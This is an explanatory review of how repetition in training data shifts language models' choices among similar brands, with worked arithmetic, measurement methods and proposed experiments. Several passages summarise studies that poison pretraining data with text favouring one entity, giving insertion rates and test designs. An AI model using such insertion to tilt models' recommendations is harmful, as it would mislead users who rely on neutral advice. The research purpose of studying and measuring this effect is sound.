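# How repetition in training data shifts AI models' later choices among similar items

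## What repetition teaches a model, and what counts as a choice between similar items

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text that mention a few running-shoe brands, web browsers and programming libraries far more often than their rivals. When a user later asks a model to choose among similar items, it often favours one of the familiar names. Researchers have documented this pattern for goods including coffee machines, electronics and clothing, but they disagree about its cause.

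In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models a list of ten moisturisers with the same active ingredients, volume, price, rating (4.5 out of 5) and number of reviews (5,000). One was CeraVe, a well-known brand. The other nine had invented names such as AquaVita Rejuvenate and HydraSync Therapy. The products differed only in name and in a brief, neutral description. A model with no preference would recommend CeraVe about one time in ten. Across four skincare lists of this kind, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

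The specifications give no reason to prefer CeraVe, so the likeliest place to look is in what training attached to the name.

### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probability of a brand name that spans several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each calculated given all the tokens before it.

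Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The prediction loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is almost zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

A toy corpus shows what this does with repetition. Suppose the frame "I bought a pair of ___" occurs 100 times, with brand A in the gap 90 times and brand B 10 times. Each name is a single token and nothing else ever fills the gap. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its average loss is

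$$L(p) = -0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest where $0.9/p = 0.1/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.9$ and a loss of about 0.33. An even split between the brands gives a loss of 0.69. Overconfidence also raises the loss, to 0.47 at $p = 0.99$, because each of the ten B sentences then has a loss of 4.6.

Training reaches the minimum in small steps. In the standard set-up, where the model turns a score for each token into a probability, a sentence with A raises A's score in proportion to $1-p$, and a sentence with B lowers it in proportion to $p$. These changes cancel when $90(1-p) = 10p$, which again gives $p = 0.9$. The model therefore makes A nine times as likely as B, even though the hundred sentences only record who bought what and contain no praise for A.

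### How a lead becomes a sweep

When a model gives A a probability of 0.9, how often it outputs A depends on decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into text. The most basic rule, which *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes as greedy search, always picks the most likely token. Under this rule, a model trained on the toy corpus outputs A every time, even though B filled a tenth of the gaps.

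The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting a setting called temperature. A temperature of $T$ amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. At $T = 0.5$ that means squaring:

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 0.988.$$

Odds of 9 to 1 have become odds of 81 to 1.

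| Decoding rule | Share of answers naming A |
|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 95.8% |
| Temperature 1 | 90% |
| Temperature 2 | 75% |

A model's output matches the frequencies in its training text only at temperature 1. Chu and Hou ran their trials at 0.7, which widens any lead a name has. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a word with a learned probability of 0.45, which a model should write 45% of the time and over-represents if it always writes it. Even a tiny lead can have this effect. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51, for which the most probable run of 100 flips is 100 heads. So a model that answers A every time under greedy search might favor A by 90 to 10 or by 51 to 49, and no one can tell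 which from the answers alone.

### Frequency in a context

The toy model learned how often A fills one particular gap, which is different from how often A occurs overall. If we add 20 sentences of the form "I recommend ___", 15 with B and 5 with A, brand A has 95 mentions and B has 25. A is still far ahead on exposure, the number of times an item appears in the training text under any of its names. But the best prediction after "I recommend" is B, with probability 0.75, so this model will name A when asked what people buy and B when asked for advice.

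Real models behave this way too. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested the base model (the model as it is after pretraining) of Tulu 3 8B, an open system with a saved copy from each training stage. The base model continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 samples, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. Parikh also looked at the 16 product categories in which current assistants mostly recommend a different brand from the one they name. Advice phrasing raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of the 16, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one.

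These samples show what the model learned but not the phrase counts in its training data. They suggest that web text tends to mention Chrome when naming famous browsers and Firefox when recommending one. But unlike the toy model, a real model does not keep a separate count for each phrase. It generalises across similar wordings, so a sentence about trying out browsers can affect its prediction after "I recommend" without containing those words. A raw count of mentions is therefore only a rough guide to any single answer.

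### What later training changes

A base model continues text. Given "Which running shoe should I buy?", it may well write another question, since questions often come in lists. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining on different text, so the arithmetic of the toy corpus also applies here. If the example answers name A nine times as often as B in some context, training moves the model's probabilities for A and B in that context towards a nine-to-one ratio.

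Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other, measured against the model's probabilities before DPO began. Older pipelines achieve a similar result in two stages, as Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Developers first train a separate reward model to give each answer a score that stands in for human preference, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. DPO uses the same kind of preference data without a reward model.

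DPO can shift the relative probability of two brands even when their names appear equally often in the training data. Suppose two answers are identical except that the better one recommends B and the worse one recommends A. Each name appears once, yet training on the pair makes B more probable relative to A. After enough such pairs, a brand's probability partly reflects which answers a judge preferred and no longer estimates how often the brand occurs in any text.

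### The comparison with mere exposure in people

Psychologists call liking that grows with repetition the mere exposure effect. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough by itself to improve a person's attitude towards it. He defined "mere" exposure as a condition that just makes the thing accessible to perception, with no reward and nothing further to learn about it.

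Half of Zajonc's evidence is correlational. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the preferred word was also the more frequent one in print. Similarly, the rank correlation between how much people liked various countries, cities, trees, fruits, vegetables and flowers and how frequent their names were ranged from .81 to .89. Zajonc recognised that these correlations don't show which causes which, since people may like roses because there are many of them, or grow many because they like them.

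Zajonc therefore varied exposure experimentally. He told 72 people that the study concerned the pronunciation of foreign words, then had them see and say invented seven-letter "Turkish" words 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times each. They then guessed whether each of twelve words, two of them new, meant something bad or something good, on a scale from 0 to 6. Ratings averaged 2.56 for new words and 3.61 for words shown 25 times. Different people saw the same word at different frequencies, with each word used at every frequency, so the pleasantness of particular words could not explain the difference. All twelve words scored higher when people had seen them more often. Practice at pronouncing the words might have explained the result, so Zajonc repeated the design with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, and found the effect for all but one character. He also found it for nine of twelve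 faces in yearbook photographs, when people rated how much they might like the man pictured.

The study closest to a brand choice was one that Zajonc reviewed. Becknell, Wilson and Baird showed women nonsense syllables 1, 4, 7 or 10 times, then offered them boxes of nylon stockings branded with those syllables. The women tended to choose the box with the syllable they had seen more often.

The comparison with language models holds in one important respect, which is that repetition without praise can tilt a later response. A hundred purchase records do this in the toy corpus. Christian and colleagues' result on reward models also resembles Zajonc's word counts. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply, and found that the models overvalue frequent tokens.

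The comparison fails elsewhere, because Zajonc measured an attitude and psychologists' theories about his result concern what goes on in a person. Stafford and Grimes (2012) review the main explanations in *Memory Enhances the Mere Exposure Effect*. One is that familiar things are easier to process and people mistake this ease for liking; another is that familiarity relieves uncertainty. In their own experiment, they put unknown brand logos in the corner of lecture slides, and students were more likely to prefer an exposed logo when they believed, rightly or wrongly, that they recognised it. Nobody has established that a language model has a feeling of liking that these theories could explain. A high next-token probability is a prediction, and calling it a preference describes only the output.

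Unlike a person shown a nonsense word on a card, a model trained on text that mentions a brand often also learns about the product. A page that mentions CeraVe, for example, may add that dermatologists recommend it or that it suits dry skin. Chu and Hou accept that this applies to their result, since their "brand" factor covers product lines, endorsements and consumer sentiment as well as the name. They leave separating these to later work.

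People and models also respond differently to the number of repetitions. Zajonc found that people's attitudes became more favorable with the logarithm of frequency, so early exposures count most and later ones add little to something already familiar. In the toy corpus, only A's share matters. If every sentence were doubled, to 180 and 20, the best prediction would still be 0.9, whereas Zajonc's finding implies that people would like both brands more. Absolute counts may still matter for very rare names, which a model can fail to learn at all.

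Models respond differently to repetition within a conversation. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models simulated social media feeds in which one statement recurred, then asked them to rate that statement and new ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fitted the mere exposure effect, rating repeated statements higher on truth, importance, sentiment and interest. For Gemma-3-4b-it, the effect was mainly on truth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on the other scales, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. The repetition was in the prompt and did not alter the models' parameters, so the study is weak evidence about training, but it does count against assuming that mere exposure explains what models do.

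### Similar items, and text about them

A choice here means the option that a model favours, measured by either its answers or the probabilities it gives to each option. Options are interchangeable when they serve the user's stated purpose equally well, so that only their names distinguish them for that purpose. Two moisturisers with the same specifications are interchangeable for a user who asks only for a moisturiser, but not if she adds that perfume irritates her skin and only one of them is unscented. Consistently picking the same option from an interchangeable set is not necessarily a mistake. A shopper comparing ten labels that are identical except for the brand might sensibly take the brand she has heard of, guessing that its reputation is worth something.

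Text can mention an item neutrally, as in "I bought a pair of A", or endorse it over a rival, as in "A lasts longer than B". Both expose the model to A's name once, but the endorsement also teaches it which name to expect in a comparison. "I recommend A" falls somewhere between, since it praises A without naming a rival. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers mixed text favouring one of two competing entities into the pretraining data, at rates between 0.001% and 0.1% of all tokens. They then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a completion favouring that entity than to the same completion with the names swapped. A shift after such training could come from the repeated name or from the favourable content, so it cannot show what repetition alone does.

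### Three explanations

One view is that the more often pretraining text names an item, the more a model favours it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) come close to this view in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, where they trace models' judgments of popularity mainly to frequency in the training data. Chu and Hou hold instead that familiarity decides the pick only when the options look the same, and that a rival with even a slightly better rating usually wins. Parikh holds that pretraining supplies the candidates and later training with DPO largely settles which one the model recommends, so models name Nike when asked for a running-shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one.

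## How exposure and choice are measured

A study of exposure and choice must measure how often the training text names each item and how strongly the model favours it. Both are hard to get right, and a bad count or the way the question is asked can make exposure and preference look linked when they aren't, or hide a real link.

### Counting mentions in open training text

Nobody can scan trillions of tokens afresh for every brand, so researchers build an index once and search that. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine built on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of what follows it. For the text "Nike beat Brooks and Nike won", the list is:

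| Place in list | Text from that position on |
|---|---|
| 1 | and Nike won |
| 2 | beat Brooks and Nike won |
| 3 | Brooks and Nike won |
| 4 | Nike beat Brooks and Nike won |
| 5 | Nike won |
| 6 | won |

A sorted index of the text places all mentions of a name next to each other. To count mentions of "Nike", the program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, then calculates the count from the distance between them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of the phrase's length. Counts from separate indexes can be added together, so a researcher can index pretraining and post-training text separately to see how much exposure came from each.

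Mozafari and colleagues used Infini-gram to index the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Indexing took seven days on 16 machines.

Exact string counts can mismeasure how often a brand is mentioned, because brands have aliases and many of them are ambiguous. Mozafari and colleagues took alternative names from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4.1 discard any that commonly refer to something else, such as "us" for the United States of America. Keeping "Apple" would add mentions of the fruit to the count, but dropping it would leave names like "Apple Inc." and miss most of what people write about the company. The filter also affects brands unevenly, removing almost no mentions of Adidas but nearly all mentions of the running-shoe maker On.

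One remedy is to count only mentions that occur near a word from the product category. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public search service, describes queries of the form "Brooks AND running", which by default find the two terms within 100 tokens of each other. But if a term has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the count from a random subset of 50,000 documents, and the estimate can be zero even for simple pairs such as "birds" and "oil".

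Reading a sample of mentions may be safer. Suppose "Brooks" occurs two million times, and 30 of 200 randomly chosen mentions refer to the shoes. The estimate is 300,000 mentions of the shoes, give or take about 100,000. That error is tolerable when brands differ in exposure by factors of ten or a hundred.

Overlapping aliases cause double counting. If "New Balance" occurs 1,000 times and 200 of those continue as "New Balance 990", adding the two counts gives 1,200 mentions instead of 1,000. Mozafari and colleagues write that Infini-gram's AND and OR operators prevent this. The service's documentation explains both operators but gives no rule for a name nested inside another. A researcher can avoid the problem by dropping any alias that contains another alias on the list, since the shorter alias's count already includes it.

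Counts also depend on how the index stores text. Infini-gram splits a query into tokens and matches only at token boundaries, so a search for "a" counts one particular token and not every letter a. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes raw bytes instead and covers 46 terabytes of text, including web crawls from early 2025. A byte search for "Apple" also matches the start of "Applebee's", so the researcher has to subtract the count for "Applebee's".

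Total mentions can also mislead when one brand dominates purchase stories and another dominates advice. Infini-gram helps because it can return the distribution of tokens that follow a phrase such as "I recommend". For post-training data, which is much smaller, Parikh searched for requests that contained both a product category and an advice word such as "best", then recorded the first brand in each answer.

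### Stand-ins for closed models

The companies behind the best-known assistants do not publish their training text, so studies of those models need a substitute for counting how often an item appears in it. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, used Google searches. They took the average monthly number of searches for each brand's name in Italy over a year and fitted a line relating its logarithm to the share of answers that mention the brand. A slope of 1 means that a brand with ten times the searches appears in one more answer per hundred. With web search turned off, the slope was 0.87.

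Search volume measures what people in one country look up now, whereas a model may have learned from years of text from many countries. An advertising campaign can raise searches without adding much text, and a well-documented product that nobody buys any more can have a lot of text but few searches. Ambiguous names cause as much trouble in search data as in a corpus. Monaco and colleagues also included a brand only if at least one of their engines mentioned it five times or more, so their slope describes differences among brands that the models already name.

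Wikipedia page views are another way to estimate exposure, and they can be checked against OLMo's open training corpus. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views from July 2015 to December 2024 with mentions in the training text. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.755 across people, places, organisations, artworks and products, and was 0.688 for products alone.

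These figures probably overstate how closely page views track mentions. For each type, the researchers kept only the 200 entities with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, and almost any measure of fame can separate groups that far apart. The correlation was 0.343 within the most-mentioned products and 0.269 within the least-mentioned. Narrow groups lower a correlation, so the correlation across the full range of products is likely to be between these values and 0.688. Page views are useful for distinguishing household names from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two well-known shoe brands has more mentions.

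### Asking for a choice

The most natural test is to let the model answer freely. Parikh asked 102 models questions such as "Can you recommend a running shoe brand? Reply with the name only", eight times for each model and category. This shows which name a model gives when the user supplies none. It reveals little about the model's second choice, which may never appear in eight tries. The answers also depend on the instructions. When Parikh removed the request for a single name, the most common recommendation across models changed in 31% of categories. When he asked models to recommend brands and then pick one, 17% of the replies were lists, refusals or questions back to the user instead of a choice.

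With a fixed list, a model doesn't have to recall a name and every model chooses from the same options, so researchers can include obscure or invented brands. The drawback is that the list may introduce names the model would never have offered. Chu and Hou used lists of ten, while Parikh used lists of three, started the reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability that each brand would come next.

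Mozafari and colleagues asked the model to score each item's popularity from 0 to 1000 and averaged three runs. In principle, the scores show which of two items is ahead and by how much. But the model scores each item in isolation, so it may use the scale inconsistently or give the same score to two items that it would rank differently side by side. Popularity scores are also only indirect evidence about choice, because a model can rate Nike as more popular than Brooks and still recommend Brooks.

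Pairwise comparison forces the model to choose between two items at a time. The number of pairs rises quickly with the number of items, and 400 items make 79,800 pairs before any repeats. Mozafari and colleagues kept 400 entities of each type because they estimated that 5,000 would have required about 750 million prompts, compared with 4.8 million for 400.

Researchers can measure a model's preference without sampling answers by comparing the log-probabilities it assigns to two opposing statements, such as "A is more comfortable than B" and "B is more comfortable than A." *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used 20 such sentence pairs, held out from training, for each pair of entities. This method works on base models, which may not answer questions, and it detects preferences too small to show in a few samples.

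A preference in a model's log-probabilities does not always appear in its sampled answers. Parikh compared the two measures on lists that the models had written. For OLMo 3 7B after DPO, the brand that assistants generally pick received 51% of the choices by log-probability but 36% in sampled answers. For most of the other models and stages, the measures agreed within a few percentage points. Studies that rely on log-probabilities should therefore also sample some answers.

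### Long names, spellings and list order

Each extra token can only lower a name's probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.06 to "Delta", which is a single token, 0.02 to "Singapore", and 0.95 to "Airlines" after "Singapore". The full name "Singapore Airlines" then has a probability of 0.019, so Delta is about three times as likely. A common correction is to average the log-probability over the tokens, which gives −2.8 for Delta and −2.0 for Singapore Airlines, reversing the order. But averaging raises Singapore Airlines' score only because its second word is almost certain after the first, so this correction can be worse than none.

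Parikh avoids the problem of name length by comparing each name with itself across questions. If "Singapore Airlines" becomes more probable relative to "Delta" when the question changes from naming an airline to recommending one, the names' lengths cannot explain the change because they stay the same. Two answers that contain both names in swapped positions also have equal lengths. The order in which the question lists the names still needs balancing.

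Spelling variants split a brand's probability. If a model gives "Häagen-Dazs" 0.06, "Haagen-Dazs" 0.05 and a rival 0.08, the rival is more likely than either spelling but less likely than the two combined, at 0.11. The researcher should add the variants' probabilities, not their logarithms. Variants should also be combined when counting sampled answers, using a table that maps spellings and product names to a single brand.

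List order can affect models' choices more than brand does. In one experiment, Chu and Hou varied product quality, list position and brand together. Position explained 6.5% of the variation in the models' rankings, and brand explained 1.2%. Parikh found that base models favour whichever brand is listed first.

The usual correction for position bias is to ask in both orders and average the results. If a model picks A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. For longer lists, Monaco and colleagues used ten orders of five pages, with each page appearing equally often in every position. Averaging can hide position bias, though, because a model that always picks the first item averages 0.5, the same as a model with no preference. Studies should therefore also report how often the model picks the same item in both orders.

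### From pairwise wins to a scale

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise results into one scale. It gives each item a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

Suppose a model compares three brands, A, B and C, 30 times per pair, half in each order. A beats B 20 times to 10, A beats C 24 times to 6, and B beats C 20 times to 10. That makes 44 wins for A, 30 for B and 16 for C.

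*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) sets out a standard way to find the strengths. Start with equal values, then repeatedly replace each one with

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(s_i + s_j)},$$

where $w_i$ is the number of wins for $i$ and $n_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. After each round, rescale the strengths to sum to one.

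With all strengths at 1/3, each pair sums to 2/3, so every denominator is 30/(2/3) + 30/(2/3) = 90. The new strength of A is 44/90 = 0.489. In the next round, A's denominator is 30/(0.489 + 0.333) + 30/(0.489 + 0.178) = 81.5, so its strength is 44/81.5 = 0.540, or 0.535 after rescaling.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.312 | 0.153 |
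| 3 | 0.554 | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Limit | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

The fitted strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. They imply that A beats B two times in three and beats C four times in five, which matches the counts exactly. Real data rarely fit this well. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, all by the same margin, the fitted strengths would be equal and would not show the cycle.

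When every pair of items is compared equally often, ranking by total wins gives the same order as the Bradley-Terry model, so the model is mostly useful when some pairs are compared more often than others. Even then, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that strengths become unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected. If an item never loses, a larger strength always fits better, so the estimate has no upper limit. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) recommends penalised estimates for such cases. It also notes that the standard method assumes independent comparisons, so thirty runs of one prompt would violate that assumption.

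Researchers can also fit the model to probabilities instead of wins, which preserves the difference between a slight preference and a strong one. *Who can we trust?*, a 2026 paper on language models as judges, describes this version and cautions against using raw probabilities, because an option's position in the prompt distorts them.

### What chance alone would produce

If a brand wins 60% of its comparisons, some of those wins may be due to the wording, the list or luck. Invented brands give one baseline. Chu and Hou created theirs by having GPT-4o-mini propose 30 names for each type of product. They removed names that had more than 100 Google results or prompted any of the three test models to recall specific product knowledge, which left 36.

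A name that never appeared in training can still affect a model's choice. "PureGlow Essence" consists of familiar words with their own associations, and a model may treat an odd name as a sign of a dubious product. Chu and Hou argue that models do not penalize invented names in general. But a small penalty, one that a better rating could outweigh, would still be hard to distinguish from a preference for the known brand.

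In training experiments, the natural baseline is a model of the same size that never saw the added text. The smallest untreated model in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* favoured the chosen entity 55.3% of the time. The lightest treatment brought this to 58.3%, a rise of 3.0 points. Comparing the treated model with an even split instead would overstate the rise as 8.3 points.

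Repeated runs show how much a sampled answer varies. If a model picks A half the time, A's observed share has a standard error of 18 percentage points over eight runs and 5 over 100. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, sampled nine open-weight models repeatedly and found that each model's top choices settled quickly, while different models disagreed substantially. More runs of one question therefore soon stop helping, and adding questions and models is more useful.

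Monaco and colleagues collected 38,400 rankings in their main experiment, but from only 24 shopping questions. To calculate uncertainty, they repeatedly drew 24 questions at random, with replacement, and kept all the rankings for each. Treating the 38,400 rankings as independent would have made the error bars far too narrow.

A split-half check measures how often a model's answer changes when the question stays the same. Parikh divided the runs of his naming question into two halves and found that a model's most common answer in one half matched the other 85% of the time. When the question changed from naming to recommending, the match fell to 57%. Of those 43 points of disagreement, 15 arise by chance, so only the remaining 28 can count as an effect of the question.

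### Separating exposure from quality

People write more about good products, so even perfect measures of exposure and choice leave open which of the two, repetition or quality, the model has picked up. The simplest approach is a regression across real brands:

$$\ln s_i = a + b\log_{10}x_i + c\,q_i + e_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the brand's strength, $x_i$ its exposure, $q_i$ a measure of quality such as a laboratory score, and $e_i$ whatever remains. The coefficient $b$ is the change in log-strength for ten times the exposure at equal measured quality. As in the toy corpus, doubling every count changes nothing.

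The estimate of $b$ is only reliable if $q$ measures quality well. If the laboratory tests cushioning but not durability, and durable shoes attract more mentions, then $b$ includes the effect of durability. Customer ratings can also miss parts of quality, and fame can raise them, so controlling for them may remove part of a real exposure effect. Regression can establish that mentions predict choices in a real market, but not that adding mentions would change those choices.

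In a matched pair, two items have the same description but different names. Monaco and colleagues made such pairs from real product pages by replacing the brand, product name and web address and leaving every other word unchanged. They chose a page that models had ranked near the middle of five, so that its rank could rise or fall. In Chu and Hou's test of identically described moisturisers, CeraVe won every trial, so its score had no room to rise.

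Product text can reveal the brand even without its name. When Monaco and colleagues removed the names and asked models to guess, the models identified the brand 38% of the time, though the name effect was no larger on the pages they recognised. A real brand name, such as CeraVe, also carries a reputation. Matching products on stated quality can therefore show that the name affects the choice, but not whether repetition or reputation causes that effect.

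Controlled insertion deals with this by changing the training text. The experimenter decides which item gets extra mentions, so the item's quality cannot have caused them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch on data that included 40 short texts favouring one entity, added at three different rates. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports an earlier test of the same kind and measures the rise in answers favouring the promoted item.

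Both experiments inserted favourable claims rather than neutral mentions, and repeated them in an unusual way. The largest model in the later study trained on about 52 billion tokens, and the highest insertion rate amounts to 52 million tokens of inserted text. If each of the 40 texts had about 60 tokens, the model trained on each one more than 20,000 times. Mentions of real brands are spread across many different sentences, and a model may learn differently from that variety.

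| Design | What varies | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on real brands | Natural exposure | Whether mentions predict choices | Whether unmeasured quality explains the link |
| Matched pairs | The name on a fixed description | Whether the name matters at equal stated quality | Whether repetition or reputation gives the name its value |
| Controlled insertion | The training text | Whether the added text changes choices | Whether the effect holds for larger models and natural text |

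### A worked design for running shoes

A study of running shoes could combine all three designs. The researcher would train five models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 52 billion tokens of web text, then index that text. Training each model would take roughly nine hours on four computers with H100 chips, based on the timing in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

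The experiment needs 105 invented shoe brands, all with a count of zero in the index. Five never appear in the training text and serve as fixed comparison brands. The other 100 are split into five groups of 20, with 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mentions per name, depending on the group. The groups rotate across five runs so that every name is used once at each number of mentions, much as Zajonc rotated his invented words. The added sentences are neutral and varied, such as "She wore her X shoes to the start line." At 20 tokens each, they make up just under 0.01% of the training text.

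Each model then compares each of the 100 names with the five opponents, in both list orders and across 20 questions, for a total of 20,000 log-probability readings per model. All listings have the same price and a rating of 4.5 stars. A sample of written answers is used to check whether any shift in probability also appears in the model's output.

The main result is the average change in how often a model chooses a name after 10,000 mentions compared with none. If that change varies between names with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 100 names has a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 4.2 points.

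A shift of at least 5 points, with an interval entirely above zero, would support an exposure effect, provided that preference also rises between 10 and 10,000 mentions. If preference jumps between zero and 10 mentions but rises no further, that would suggest instead that the model only needed to learn that the name belongs to a shoe. An interval entirely between −5 and +5 points would be evidence against any effect large enough to matter. Any other result would be inconclusive.

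Three additions would help to separate the explanations:

- Five more runs use sentences that praise the brand over its rivals. If only these runs produce a shift, the content matters and repetition alone does not.
- A second set of listings gives the opponent 4.6 stars. If familiarity only breaks ties, the shift should appear at equal ratings and largely vanish here. The researcher must first confirm that models this small favour the better rating when neither name has any exposure.
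- Each model goes through SFT and DPO on data that contain none of the names, and the researcher repeats the measurements after each stage. If the shift survives SFT and disappears after DPO, later training decides the pick.

The same models can also compare 40 real shoe brands in 780 pairs. With 40 brands, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43 between log exposure and strength. The researcher compares the slope for real brands, adjusted for laboratory scores, with the slope for invented ones. Similar slopes would suggest that repetition accounts for much of the advantage of well-known brands. A steep slope for real brands and a flat one for invented brands would suggest that the advantage comes from reputation, or from some aspect of quality that the laboratory didn't measure.

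## The view that repetition sets the preference

In its simplest form, this view holds that a model recommends whatever its training text mentions most, whether or not anyone praised it. Training makes frequent names probable, and the model produces probable names when a user asks for a suggestion. Mozafari and colleagues make this claim about popularity judgments, which they describe as "primarily shaped by pretraining statistics rather than external popularity signals". Monaco and colleagues suggest something similar for shopping advice, where popular brands may have an initial advantage because pretraining text overrepresents them.

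### Frequency, recall and comparison

Unless a web search supplies the name, a model can only recommend a brand it can recall, and recall depends heavily on how often something appears in the training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For a fact such as the capital of France, they counted the training documents that contain both "France" and "Paris". After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the model's chance of recalling a fact rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count (r = 0.93). The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but strong after 125 billion.

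Frequency is a weaker guide to any single fact. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, and predicting that the model would recall every fact above it and none below was right 82% of the time. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been right almost as often. Frequency may therefore explain why a model never suggests an obscure shoe brand, but not how it chooses between well-known brands such as Nike and Brooks.

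Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied a task closer to a choice. They asked models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the training text mentions France about three times as often, so a model that picks the name mentioned more often will get this wrong.

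The researchers trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch and saved copies during training. For each copy, they checked how well three things predicted its answers: which country the model had seen more often by that point, which one the question named first, and which one was actually larger. Frequency was the best predictor at first, and then position was. The true answer became the best predictor only if the training text included enough worked examples of the task.

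Chan and colleagues then trained models on text in which every country appeared about equally often. The early bias towards frequent names became much weaker, and nearly disappeared when they also evened out how often each name appeared in the worked examples. The countries' areas had not changed, so this is causal evidence that unequal repetition can bias a model's answers.

In the same experiment, the influence of frequency peaked about 200 steps into training and had faded by step 1,000. Models given too few worked examples to learn the task ended up favouring whichever country came first, or whichever came last, rather than the more frequent name. Frequency still had some effect late in training, since the models were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name. The phases came in the same order in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, although some models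 skipped phases on some tasks. The influence of frequency might last longer in choices between interchangeable shoes because, unlike questions about area, they have no right answer for a model to learn.

### Popularity judgments in OLMo 3

The most direct test of this view uses models whose entire training text is available to count. Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions of 2,000 entities (400 each of people, places, organisations, artworks and products) in 7.4 trillion tokens. They compared these counts with the judgments of two models trained on that text, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. For every pair of entities within a type, they asked each model three times which was more popular and took the majority answer. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to convert the results into a scale.

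The table shows the rank correlation of the number of mentions with the larger model's judgments and with Wikipedia page views, averaged over the five types.

| Entities | Judgments of the 32B model | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 of each type | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| The 200 with the fewest mentions | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| The 200 with the most mentions | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The smaller model did less well. Its judgments correlated with mentions at 0.74 overall, slightly less than with page views. The correlation also depended on the method. When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 1000 instead of a comparison, it was 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one.

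As with page views, much of the high correlation of 0.795 comes from using only the most and least mentioned entities. A ranking that put the 200 famous entities above the 200 obscure ones, but ordered each half at random, would still have a correlation of about 0.75 with the true order. This is because the ranks from 1 to 400 have a variance of about 13,333, and the difference between the halves accounts for 10,000 of that.

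The correlations within each half are therefore more useful for judging how well a model orders items of similar fame. For products, the larger model's correlations were 0.48 in the less-mentioned half and 0.43 in the more-mentioned half. These associations are real, but a model could still often rank the less-mentioned of two well-known brands higher.

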